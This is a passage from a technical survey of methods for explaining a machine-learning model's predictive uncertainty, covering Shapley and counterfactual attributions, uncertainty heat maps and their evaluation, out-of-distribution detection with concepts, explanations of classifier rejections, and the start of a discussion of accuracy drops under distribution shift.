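where v(S) is the entropy when the model knows only the features in the set S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before j. No other rule meets a short list of conditions, among them that the shares add up to the total and that a feature which never changes anything gets nothing.

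Both findings raise the uncertainty because they are evidence of pneumonia in a patient who would otherwise probably not have it. The shadow's larger share doesn't mean anything is wrong with the image. A feature that moves the probability from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses the prediction but adds no uncertainty, because the entropy is 0.97 bits at both values.

The shares also depend on the baseline. The example starts from the uncertainty of someone who knows nothing about the patient. Watson and colleagues define another version that starts from the model's average uncertainty over all patients. If that average were 0.30 bits, the shares would add up to 0.67 bits instead of 0.47. The baseline serves as Miller's foil, so readers need to know which baseline the method used.

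Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features give more than a million sets, so researchers have to approximate the values for images. The same rule can divide other totals. For example, it can split a fall in accuracy among several changes in the data.

A feature can affect how closely two predicted quantities are linked without changing the uncertainty about either one. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast of the temperatures at noon and 1 p.m. A method that divides the uncertainty separately for each hour gives such a feature exactly zero. Koenen and colleagues therefore divide the joint entropy among the features, using the fact that H(noon, 1 p.m.) = H(noon) + H(1 p.m. | noon). A feature's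 joint share is then its share of the uncertainty about noon plus its share of the uncertainty about 1 p.m. that would remain if the noon temperature were known.

### Searching for an input without the doubt

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain. The changed input, called a counterfactual uncertainty explanation, is close to the original but has low uncertainty. For an untidy handwritten digit, it might be the same digit with the lower part corrected.

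Adjusting the pixels directly doesn't work well. It tends to produce a speckled pattern that lowers the uncertainty estimate without making the digit any easier to read. Antorán and colleagues avoid this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code and rebuilds the input from the code. They search over codes, so that every candidate resembles the training data. If x(z) is the input rebuilt from code z, and x₀ is the original, the search minimises

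$$L(z) = U\big(x(z)\big) + d\big(x(z), x_0\big)$$

where U is the model's uncertainty and d is a measure of distance. The search starts from the code of the original input. At each step it rebuilds the input, computes the uncertainty and the distance, and adjusts the code to reduce their sum, for at most 35 steps. The difference between the final input and the original shows which features changed.

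This method might still find a change that lowers the network's uncertainty without making the input less ambiguous. To check, Antorán and colleagues trained a separate generator on real data, treated it as the ground truth, and trained their models on artificial data drawn from it. They could then calculate whether an altered input was really less ambiguous. They compared the method with two alternatives on five datasets, for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and scored how much uncertainty each removed for a given amount of change. The counterfactual method won outright in four of the ten comparisons, including both for handwritten digits. An alternative that masks features did better in several comparisons on small tabular datasets.

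The explanations also seemed to help people predict when a model would be uncertain. Antorán and colleagues showed machine learning students one uncertain case and one certain case, then asked whether the model would be certain about a third. The students were right 82% of the time when the certain case came from the counterfactual method, 62% when it was chosen by other people or at random, and 53% when it came from a linear approximation. Each group had only ten students, but the gap is large.

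The method's main weakness is its dependence on the autoencoder. When the autoencoder had too little capacity, just compressing and rebuilding an uncertain digit lowered the classifier's entropy significantly. The highlighted pixels then included details that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not those details had made the classifier uncertain. Woodward's account of interventions rules out this kind of side effect.

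There may also be several ways to change an input so that the model becomes sure. An ambiguous digit could become a clear 4 or a clear 9, and a single counterfactual would show only one. *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set of changes within a fixed distance of the original's code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a method for summarising such changes across many inputs. This would be more useful to someone auditing a model than to someone with a single case.

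### Tracing uncertainty back to pixels

The difference between two images is a crude measure of how much each pixel matters, since a large change in brightness may have little effect on the uncertainty. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, measure the effect along a path between the images instead. They start from a counterfactual with almost no uncertainty and turn it gradually into the original. At each point on the path, they multiply the change in each pixel by the effect of that pixel on the entropy H, then add up the results:

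$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i A_i = H(x) - H(x_0) \approx H(x)$$

Here α runs from 0 at the counterfactual x₀ to 1 at the original x. For an X-ray with an entropy of 0.97 bits, the shares of all the pixels would add up to about 0.97 bits.

An older method, integrated gradients, usually follows a straight path from a black image to the input. Pixels that are black in the input never change along that path, so the method attributes none of the uncertainty to them, even if a dark patch makes the model unsure. The intermediate images are also unlike anything in the training data. Perez and colleagues keep them realistic by following a path through an autoencoder's latent space, then add a short straight step at the end to correct for reconstruction error.

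They tested the maps by blurring the highest-ranked pixels and recording the largest drop in entropy. For a classifier that detects smiles, blurring up to 5% of the image's information lowered the entropy by 32% with their method, 8% with ordinary integrated gradients and 3% with the map from a counterfactual uncertainty explanation. For handwritten digits, a straight path from the counterfactual did as well as the more elaborate path.

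*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that produces a map in a single backward pass through the ensemble, without an autoencoder or a search. The method first divides the uncertainty among the classes. For total uncertainty, each class gets its term of the entropy formula, so if the model predicts 0.6 for "pneumonia" and 0.4 for "no pneumonia", "pneumonia" gets 0.44 bits and "no pneumonia" gets 0.53. The method then passes these amounts back to the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities, in proportions that depend on how strongly each raw score affects each probability. Finally, it uses an ordinary saliency method to find the pixels that influence each raw score, and assigns the amounts to those pixels.

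The pixels' shares add up to the total uncertainty here too, but this is weak evidence that the map is right. The method rescales each saliency map to sum to one, so the shares would add up even if the map highlighted the wrong pixels.

The blurring test is more informative. Wang and colleagues blurred at most 2% or 5% of the pixels in images from four datasets. Averaged over these tests, the largest drop in epistemic uncertainty was 61% for their method, 58% for a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image, and 39% for the counterfactual method. The results varied widely by dataset. With 5% of pixels blurred, the counterfactual method was slightly ahead on handwritten digits, at 87% against 85%, but far behind on photographs of house numbers, at 35% against 76%.

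The blurring test leaves out aleatoric uncertainty because blurring is likely to increase it. Both papers score each image by the best result at any stage of the blurring. If blurring ten pixels lowers the uncertainty and blurring twenty raises it again, the score is based on the result at ten. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it makes all of them look better than a fixed amount of blurring would.

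Wang and colleagues also used the maps during training to direct a network's attention to informative regions. With small training sets, average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 51.4%. The gain is useful, but it doesn't confirm that the maps had located the causes of the uncertainty, because the attention weights also change how the network learns.

### When features matter in combination

All these methods produce one number per feature, which is a problem if the uncertainty depends on how features combine. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty as the variance of an ensemble's predictions. The variance squares the differences between predictions, so it contains squares of single features and products of pairs of features. Bley and colleagues call these second-order effects and conclude that they dominate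 predictive uncertainty.

Their method first explains each member's prediction separately, with any standard method that divides a prediction among features. It then computes how these contributions vary and covary across the ensemble. If e_i is the contribution of feature i, the variance of the prediction is

$$s^2 = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(e_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

provided that each member's contributions add up to its prediction. The variances form the diagonal of a matrix, and the covariances fill the rest.

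Two linear models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both predict 1 for the input (1, 1). The first feature contributes 1 in one model and 0 in the other, so its contribution has a variance of 0.25, and so does the second feature's. When one contribution is high the other is low, so their covariance is −0.25. The variance of the prediction is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance, which is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

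| Input | Predictions | Variance of each contribution | Covariance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

A map that shows only the diagonal gives each feature 0.25 in both rows. It therefore shows uncertainty for the input (1, 1), where there is none, and looks the same for (1, −1), where the models disagree completely. Adding each feature's covariances to its own variance gives 0 per feature in the first row and 0.5 in the second, which add up to the correct totals.

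Surprisingly, the diagonal did better in the paper's own tests. Bley and colleagues removed features in order of importance on seven datasets and measured how quickly the variance fell. With the best underlying explanation method, the average score was 0.269 for the diagonal and 0.284 for the version with covariances, where lower is better. They suggest this is because interactions are hard to assign to single features, and information about them becomes unreliable as the test removes more features. The choice of test cases may also have helped the diagonal, because the tests used the 100 most uncertain examples in each dataset. This excludes cases like (1, 1), where the covariances cancel the uncertainty.

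The full matrix can be more informative than either summary. Bley and colleagues applied it to forecasts of German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020 and found strong interactions around midnight between high renewable production and low demand. They therefore suspected that the difference between demand and renewable production was driving the uncertainty, and over the whole month uncertainty did tend to be higher when that difference was small. This is only a correlation, but they would have been less likely to notice it from a map of single features.

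### Planting a known source of noise

Blurring and removing features show how a model reacts, but nobody knows in advance what the right answer is. A 2025 paper by Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, solves this by adding noise whose source the researchers control. Their own attribution method is simple. They give a network that predicts a number a second output, for the variance, and apply a standard explanation method to that output. The network learns both outputs by minimising

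$$\sum_i \left[\log \hat\sigma_i^2 + \frac{(y_i - \hat\mu_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

where μ̂ is the prediction and σ̂² the predicted variance. A large error costs less if the network has predicted a large variance, while the logarithm stops it from predicting a large variance everywhere.

In the main test, 70 features determined the average outcome and 5 others determined the amount of noise. For the 200 most uncertain cases, all three versions of the variance method ranked the 5 noise features at the top. The version based on Shapley values assigned them 54% of the total attribution. A reimplementation of Watson and colleagues' method assigned them 11%, and the counterfactual method assigned them 8%, barely more than the 7% they would get if all features had equal shares.

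For 200 random cases, the counterfactual method's top five features included almost none of the true noise sources. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the method was designed for uncertain inputs and other inputs have little uncertainty to remove. The more serious problem is that for uncertain cases, it found most of the right features but spread its attribution so widely that a reader could hardly have told them from the rest.

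Iversen and colleagues also made images with two handwritten digits, a white one that sets the average outcome and a grey one that sets the amount of noise. Most explanation methods highlighted the grey digit, but the version of their own method that uses integrated gradients did not. The map depends on the explanation method even when the network estimates the variance well.

Tests with planted noise are limited because real causes of uncertainty may be less tidy. Using a small dataset of red wines with no added noise, Iversen and colleagues disturbed the three features that each method ranked highest. If those features mattered, the predicted variance should then have tracked the actual errors less well, but it tracked them about as well as before for every method.

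### Five properties and eight measures

Each paper had tested its maps differently, so *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a common framework with eight measures for five properties. Four come from research on explaining predictions: correctness, consistency, continuity and compactness. The paper added the fifth, conveyance, which is whether an increase in uncertainty about a feature shows up in that feature's attribution.

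They tried the framework on the Wine Quality dataset, which has 11 features, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 100 test cases in each of five rounds. Every attribution was the diagonal of Bley and colleagues' matrix. They varied the method for explaining each member's prediction and created the ensembles with either dropout or dropconnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units.

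Three of the five explanation methods used on the wine data trace the prediction back through the network: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients, and input times gradient. The other two, SHAP and LIME, estimate contributions from random changes to the input. Schiller and colleagues included these two to check the measures. Their randomness breaks the assumptions behind the covariance method, so a good measure should give them worse scores. The table shows results with dropout.

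| Property and measure | Wine: three tracing methods | Wine: SHAP, LIME | MNIST: four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: uncertainty as top features are replaced (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.22, 1.21 | 0.75 |
| Consistency: rank correlation between repeated runs (higher is better) | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.01, 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Continuity: change in the map after a small change in the input (lower is better) | 24 to 26 | 4.5, 510 | about 0 |
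| Compactness: entropy of the map (lower is better) | 1.70 to 1.72 | 2.38, 2.36 | 3.32 to 4.04 |
| Conveyance: rise in rank of an altered feature (higher is better) | 0.72 | −0.50, −2.01 | −0.41 to −0.14 |

On the wine data, most measures passed the check. Consistency separated the methods most clearly, since SHAP's rankings of the features were almost unrelated from one run to the next. Continuity failed, giving SHAP the best score. Correctness, which matters most for a diagnosis, barely separated the good methods from the bad ones. Schiller and colleagues point out that replacing a feature to remove uncertainty can also create new uncertainty by pushing the input outside the training distribution.

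On MNIST, the researchers inverted the colours of 25 patches in each image. The altered patches tended to move down the ranking, and every method had a negative conveyance score, which means that either the maps or the measure was poor. The measure penalises a fall in rank more than it rewards the reverse rise, because it divides the change in rank by the original rank. A feature that rises from fourth to first scores 0.75, but one that falls from first to fourth scores −3. The measure also compares only ranks, without checking that the alteration made the model less certain.

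A second measure of conveyance compares each map with a mathematical approximation of how dropout's randomness should spread to the features. Its scores barely correlated with those of the rank measure. Schiller and colleagues take this as a sign that the two capture different aspects of conveyance, and conclude that nobody should judge a method by a single measure. That is sensible, but the result also suggests that "conveyance" is not yet one well-defined property.

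Dropconnect did better than dropout on most measures. This may not be due to dropconnect itself, because the researchers applied dropout to all the linear layers but dropconnect only to the last, to save computing time. The framework has not yet been used to compare the counterfactual, path or entropy-based Shapley methods with one another. Because the framework uses only the diagonal, a high score wouldn't rule out the error in the two-model example.

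### What a heat map of doubt establishes

At best, a heat map shows that the model's uncertainty depends on a certain part of the input. The counterfactual method has the most direct evidence for this, because it must alter the input and lower the uncertainty to produce an explanation. Perez, Wang and Bley and their colleagues alter the input after producing their maps, by blurring or replacing the highest-ranked features. The evidence for the entropy-based Shapley method is less direct. As Schiller and colleagues describe it, Watson and colleagues added noise to features and checked whether the attributions changed, which doesn't show that removing a highlighted feature would lower the uncertainty.

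Even when a map highlights the right part of an input, the reader still has to guess why the model is uncertain, because a bright patch over the lower left lung would fit any of the four X-rays. Maps that highlight whatever an autoencoder fails to reproduce have the same limitation, as do methods that mark spans of text.

Changing an input can also lower the model's uncertainty without resolving it. Blurring the faint shadow until it disappears may make the classifier confident that the lungs are clear. This would confirm that the shadow caused the uncertainty, but the uncertainty was justified, and blurring removed the evidence for it. A counterfactual could either remove the shadow or darken it, and either change might make the classifier confident. Perez and colleagues require the counterfactual to keep the predicted class, which determines which change to make but assumes that the prediction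 was right.

Testing what causes a model's uncertainty requires changing more than the highlighted pixels, such as the training data. Bley and colleagues trained an ensemble to classify celebrities' faces as male or female, leaving out every picture with eyeglasses. They then trained a copy further on the omitted pictures. Eyeglasses were a main source of the original ensemble's uncertainty on the test images. After the extra training, their contribution fell sharply, and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. A similar experiment with hats gave similar results.

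Bley and colleagues measured this on the 100 test images whose uncertainty had fallen most, so the effect is probably smaller on a typical picture with eyeglasses. Still, the result is good evidence that missing training data caused the uncertainty. The heat map only highlighted the eyeglasses, which could also have made the model uncertain by hiding the eyes or reflecting light. The researchers knew to look for missing data because they had removed the pictures themselves.

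## How can a system say that an input is new to it, and in what way?

A deployed classifier will receive inputs with features that nobody deliberately left out of its training data, so it needs its own way to detect them. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) defines an out-of-distribution detector in general terms as a score S(x) and a threshold γ. The detector accepts an input as familiar if S(x) ≥ γ and flags it otherwise. Developers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

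### How a detector scores one input

Some detectors compute a novelty score from the model's output, such as its highest class probability. A variant called energy uses the network's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities. Other detectors measure the input's distance from the training examples, as the Mahalanobis method does, or estimate the density of training examples around it.

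The choice of method can matter a great deal. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) showed handwritten digits to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs. Energy separated the digits from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.53, where random ranking would give 0.5, while distance to the nearest training images reached 0.95. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the ordinary photographs, the energy detector also accepted 99% of the digits, and the distance detector accepted 11%. But with ResNet-50, an older type of network, the two methods had almost equal average AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.872 over eight collections of unfamiliar images.

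Outputs can mislead because a classifier only has to learn where the boundaries between its classes run, and an input can be a long way from every boundary without resembling anything in the training data. A very simple classifier shows how this happens. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, study classifiers that store typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and assign an input to the class of the nearest one. They compare several measures of certainty, including

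$$r_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{|d_+ - d_-|}{2\,\lVert p_+ - p_-\rVert^2}, \qquad r_{\text{relative}} = \frac{d_- - d_+}{d_- + d_+}$$

where p₊ is the nearest prototype, p₋ is the nearest one from another class, and d₊ and d₋ are the squared distances to them. Suppose that there is only one measurement, with one class's prototype at 0 and the other's at 1.

| Measurement | Distance from the boundary | Relative similarity |
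|---|---|---|
| 0.526 | 0.026 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 99.5 | 0.01 |

The classifier is most certain, by the first measure, about the value of 100, which is unlike either prototype. The second measure corrects this, but it gives the same 0.10 to a measurement almost on the boundary and to one far outside the data. A low value on the second measure could therefore mean that the input is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar.

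Measuring disagreement doesn't always help either. In *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) found that dropout ranked some unfamiliar images among the most certain. They explain that extreme inputs can saturate a network, so switching off some of its units no longer changes the answer. In the same test, the 5% of images that an ensemble was least certain about were almost all unfamiliar.

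*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) points out that detectors generally return only an outlier score, without explaining it. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes the related criticism that treating novelty simply as epistemic uncertainty doesn't address what has changed in the input or how the change affects the network.

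### Unfamiliar, ambiguous or often misclassified

Sun and colleagues sort the inputs that an uncertainty method flags by comparing them with labelled examples. If g(x) stands for the internal features of input x, the density of a set D of N examples around x is

$$p(x \mid D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x' \in D} \kappa\big(g(x), g(x')\big)$$

where κ is large when two sets of features are close. They compute this density once for the training set. They then divide a separate validation set by true class a and predicted class b, and compute a density P_ab(x) for each group. For an input with predicted class ĉ, the three scores are as follows.

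| Category | Score | A high score means that the input resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | $1/p(x \mid D_{\text{train}})$ | none of the training examples |
| Near a boundary | $\sum_{c \neq \hat c} P_{cc}(x)$ | correctly classified examples of other classes |
| Often misclassified | $\sum_{c \neq \hat c} P_{c\hat c}(x)$ | examples wrongly assigned to the predicted class |

An input counts as unfamiliar if the density around it is lower than around any training example. The threshold for "often misclassified" matches the model's error rate on the validation examples, so if the model got 20% of them wrong, the threshold is set so that 20% of them exceed it. The boundary threshold can be a similar quantile. An input can be both near a boundary and often misclassified, and one that meets none of the thresholds goes into a group called "other".

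Among the X-rays, the image from the new scanner should count as unfamiliar, and the one with the faint shadow should count as near a boundary because it resembles both obvious pneumonia and healthy lungs. An image with a misleading hospital marker could fall into the third category if the validation set contained healthy patients from that hospital whom the classifier had misclassified as ill. The categories also suggest different remedies. Developers could label more data of the unfamiliar kind, fine-tune the model near a boundary, or change its features or training set to address errors away from any boundary.

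Sun and colleagues tested the categories on ordinary handwritten digits, artificial digits that blend two numerals, and pictures of clothing. The method identified every clothing picture as unfamiliar, with no false alarms. For boundary cases, precision (the share of flagged inputs that belonged in the category) and recall (the share of the category that the method found) were both 0.96.

For misclassified inputs, precision was 0.92 and recall 0.93, but half of the inputs in this test were misclassified. If only one in ten had been, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have given a precision of about 0.55. In a harder version of the test with colour photographs, precision for misclassified inputs was 0.69 and recall 0.72.

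Sun and colleagues also tried retraining models on only the training examples most similar to inputs that were both near a boundary and often misclassified. Accuracy on those inputs rose, which is useful, but the same treatment might help with any difficult group, so the improvement doesn't confirm that the category reflects the right cause.

### Which measurement is unusual?

A category applies to the whole input, but a doctor would also want to know which entries in a patient's record are unusual. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this question.

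They turn the first part of their classifier into an autoencoder by adding a decoder, which learns to rebuild each record from the same short code that the classifier uses for its prediction. Since the decoder has only learned to rebuild records like those in the training data, a large error suggests that something in the record is unusual. The method then weights each feature's error by the feature's importance to the prediction:

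$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat x_j|$$

Here x̂_j is the rebuilt value of feature j, and the weights ω_j sum to one. Each term is one feature's share of the uncertainty, so explaining the score requires no separate method.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on two sets of health records from a study of Chinese residents of Singapore and on two sets of medical images. For the image sets, they also tested whether the score detected images from other sources.

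| Dataset | Size | AUROC for the model's errors | AUROC for outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer records | 17,464 | 0.835 | – |
| Colorectal cancer records | 20,689 | 0.812 | – |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 0.786 | 0.961 to 1.000 |
| Blood cell images | 17,092 | 0.930 | 0.946 to 0.998 |

The gain over plain entropy was small for errors on the health records, with scores of 0.835 against 0.814 for lung cancer and a tie for colorectal cancer. The gain was very large for unfamiliar scans. On retinal diseases missing from the training data, the reconstruction score reached 0.977, while entropy scored 0.386. The entropy result is worse than chance because the classifier tended to be more certain about these diseases than about the ones it was trained on.

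In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. Of the total uncertainty of 0.916, "smoker" contributed 0.48, sex 0.24, alcohol 0.11 and age 0.07. An oncologist commented that one would have to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did. That explanation is sensible, but the 0.48 shows only that the decoder rebuilt "smoker" badly and that the feature was important. Testing the oncologist's explanation would require recording how much each patient smoked, retraining the model and checking whether the uncertainty fell.

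Wang and colleagues did a different test on the colorectal records. They removed the features with the highest uncertainty, retrained the model and measured its performance. Performance generally held up better than when they chose which features to remove without using the importance weights. This is evidence that the model could do without those features, but it doesn't show that measuring them better would remove the uncertainty.

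### One flagged record, three explanations

Suppose a model predicts heart disease from four measurements, and its detector flags the record of a 52-year-old patient. The errors below are in standard deviations, so that they can be compared across measurements with different units.

| Feature | Recorded | Rebuilt | Error | Importance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 154 kg | 74 kg | 5.00 | 0.3 | 1.50 |
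| Waist | 86 cm | 92 cm | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Age | 52 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 128 | 124 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Weight accounts for 88% of the total of 1.71. The patient may really weigh 154 kg, and the training data may have contained few such people. The scale may also be faulty, or a clinic may have entered the weight in pounds, in which case the patient weighs an ordinary 70 kg.

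Replacing 154 with 70 and running the model again can confirm that the recorded weight triggered the flag, but it can't show which of the three explanations is correct. The reconstruction error would almost certainly fall in all three cases, because 70 kg is a typical weight regardless of what the patient actually weighs.

Choosing between the explanations requires a test outside the model. If a second scale also shows 154 kg, the patient is unusual, and a doctor should assess the risk without relying on the model. If it shows 70 kg, the staff should look at other records from the clinic. If all the weights are too high by a factor of 2.2, they were probably recorded in pounds instead of kilograms, whereas errors of varying size would suggest a faulty scale. A unit error in every record shifts the whole population, so it is easier to find by comparing groups of records than by examining one.

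The small waist suggests that the weight is wrong, but an automatic method could identify the wrong measurement. The encoder compresses all four measurements together, so a wrong weight can also distort the rebuilt waist. If the patient does weigh 154 kg and someone mistyped the waist, the weight could still have the largest reconstruction error because that weight is rarer.

### Putting the difference in human terms

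An individual pixel doesn't have a meaning the way a feature like "weight" does, so a list of poorly reconstructed pixels would be hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues instead use concepts to explain a detector of unfamiliar images. A concept is a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to a visual pattern. Their method learns a set of concepts from familiar and unfamiliar images, then compares an image's concept scores with the average scores for familiar images of the predicted class.

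For images that the classifier labelled "dolphin", the important concepts included one that looked like dolphin skin and another that looked like the wavy surface of the sea. A detector that relies on the second concept might flag a real dolphin in an indoor pool as unfamiliar, and the explanation would show a developer why. In another case, the detector accepted an unfamiliar image as a collie because the image scored as high on "furry dog skin" as real collies do.

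To check that the concepts capture what the detector uses, Choi and colleagues rebuild the internal features from the concept scores alone and run the detector on the result. They call the fraction of its performance that survives "detection completeness":

$$\eta = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

For a detector based on the highest class probability, completeness rose from 0.774 to 0.960 when the concepts were learned to explain the detector as well as the classifier. The higher score is good evidence that these concepts contain most of the information the detector needs. People named the concepts by looking at examples, and completeness does not measure whether those names are accurate.

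Two methods from 2026 find the concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal features with a few active components, many of them recognisable patterns. Karmacharya and colleagues used a vision-language model to name each component from the images that activated it most. The names fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in the network's later layers. The researchers warn against interpreting this causally, because a mismatch in a later layer may come from a difference that arose earlier. They tested only images, and the nearest equivalent for a language model would be detecting an unfamiliar name.

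In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) add the typical concepts of the predicted class to the network's internal features for an image and measure how much the raw score for that class rises. Familiar images already contain these concepts, so their score should change little, and a large rise marks the image as new. The method detected unfamiliar retinal scans with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.52 for the highest class probability. On endoscopy images, with far less training data, it reached 0.80, below the 0.84 for the Mahalanobis distance.

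A clinician who didn't know which images were unfamiliar then looked at groups of images that the classifier had put in the same class. They named landmarks that the familiar images shared, such as the opening of the appendix, and noted that the unfamiliar image lacked its group's typical features. Chhetri and colleagues had picked the unfamiliar images because the classifier was confident about them despite very low concept activity, so the exercise doesn't show how common such cases are.

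Concepts can also be combined into rules, and *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* proposes learning these rules automatically. For example, a rule might require anything classified as a stop sign to be red and octagonal. If an input broke the rule, that would explain why the system flagged it as new.

### Explaining why a classifier declined to answer

Some classifiers have a reject option, which means that they decline to answer when their certainty r(x) is below a threshold θ. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues explain a refusal by finding the smallest change that would have led to an answer:

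$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(x') \geq \theta$$

This resembles a counterfactual uncertainty explanation, but the search can stop as soon as the classifier is certain enough to answer. For a cancer test, the explanation might be that the classifier would have answered if two blood values had been closer to normal.

Artelt and colleagues tested this by creating refusals with a known cause. They added noise to a random 30% of the features in four datasets and kept only the inputs that the classifier accepted before the change and refused after it. The explanations included between 45% and 100% of the altered features, depending on the dataset and the measure of certainty.

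Some of the high figures mean very little, because the explanations changed almost every feature. With a certainty measure based on probabilities, the explanations for a wine dataset found every altered feature, but they typically changed 12.7 of the 13 features. A crude baseline, the nearest training example that the classifier would accept, found every altered feature in every dataset, but for the wine data it usually differed from the input in all 13. The results for relative similarity are more convincing. On breast cancer data, its explanations found 99% of the altered features and typically changed 13 of 30. Boundary distance found 45% on the same data, but its explanations changed about four features, so they could not have included all nine altered ones.

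That method works only for prototype classifiers. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) extends the idea to any classifier. It fits a small decision tree to the classifier's refusals on similar inputs, then explains the tree. In the same kind of test, the tree's most important features included 18% to 58% of the altered ones, and the smallest changes included 4% to 50%. The tree only approximates the classifier, and in this test its explanations often missed the reason for the refusal.

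An explanation can also rule causes out. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, generate statements such as "even if the message had contained no attachment, the filter would still have declined to classify it". These explanations should leave out the altered features, and they included only 8% to 21% of them. But each set of explanations changed so few features that it could hardly have included many. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) takes a simpler approach and shows the nearest training examples from the predicted class and from every other class. If none of them resembles the input, the user can see that the input is new, but has to work out how it differs without help.

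### New inputs and wrong answers

Whether a new kind of input leads to an error depends on what is new about it. A digit classifier given a picture of a shoe will always be wrong, because the true class is not one it can choose. If only the scanner or the background is new, the answer may well be right. For example, Bley and colleagues' ensemble gained only 0.3 points of accuracy when they trained it on images with eyeglasses, which its training data had lacked, although the gain was probably larger on those kinds of images.

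Errors on familiar inputs are common too. Choi and colleagues' animal classifier correctly classified 92.13% of new photographs of the 50 kinds of animal in its training data. A perfect novelty detector would flag none of these photographs, so it would miss the nearly 8% that the classifier got wrong.

Wang and colleagues' results for retinal scans reflect both problems. They tested whether their score detected errors on a mix of 1,000 ordinary test scans and 618 scans of the same conditions from another source. The score distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 0.961, but errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.786. The two figures should have been about the same if the classifier had been wrong about all the outside scans and right about all the ordinary ones, so it must have been right about some outside scans, wrong about some ordinary ones, or both. Wang and colleagues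 don't report accuracy separately for the outside scans, so we can't tell how large each effect was. Scanning the same eyes on both sources' machines would be a better test, because if the classifier were right about one scan and wrong about the other, the disease could not be the reason.

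## When accuracy falls after deployment, which change in the data caused it?

The methods so far explain a model's uncertainty about one input. A hospital may also find that a model's accuracy across its patients has fallen from 85% last year to 79% this year. No single patient explains that drop, so the cause has to be some difference between last year's data and this year's.

Such differences come in two kinds. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, P(X), as when a hospital takes over the patients of a nursing home and starts to see more people over 80. Outcome shift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, P(Y | X), as when a new follow-up programme makes the same kind of patient less likely to be readmitted. (Many papers call this concept shift or concept drift.)

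*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedies. For covariate shift, developers retrain the model on the old data, giving more weight to the kinds of case that have become common. For outcome shift, they collect outcomes from the new population and recalibrate the model. Feng and colleagues add that distinguishing only between these two shifts is often too coarse to act on. A diagnosis may be more common at one hospital because its patients are sicker, which calls for retraining, or because its staff record diagnoses differently, which calls for a change in record-keeping.

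### Dividing a loss among mechanisms

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For patients in intensive care, arrows might run from age to vital signs and from both to death. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. Age has no causes in the graph, so its mechanism is how common each age is.

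*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives an example of why this is useful. If the users of a service become younger and more active, but users of any given age are as active as before, only the mechanism for age has changed, and the extra activity is a consequence of the users being younger.

Zhang and colleagues treat the mechanisms as the contributors among which the Shapley value divides a total, here the rise in the model's average loss. For this they need the loss in mixed populations, where some mechanisms have their new form and the rest keep their old one. If S is the set of mechanisms that have changed, and pa_i stands for the direct causes of variable i, the mixed population is

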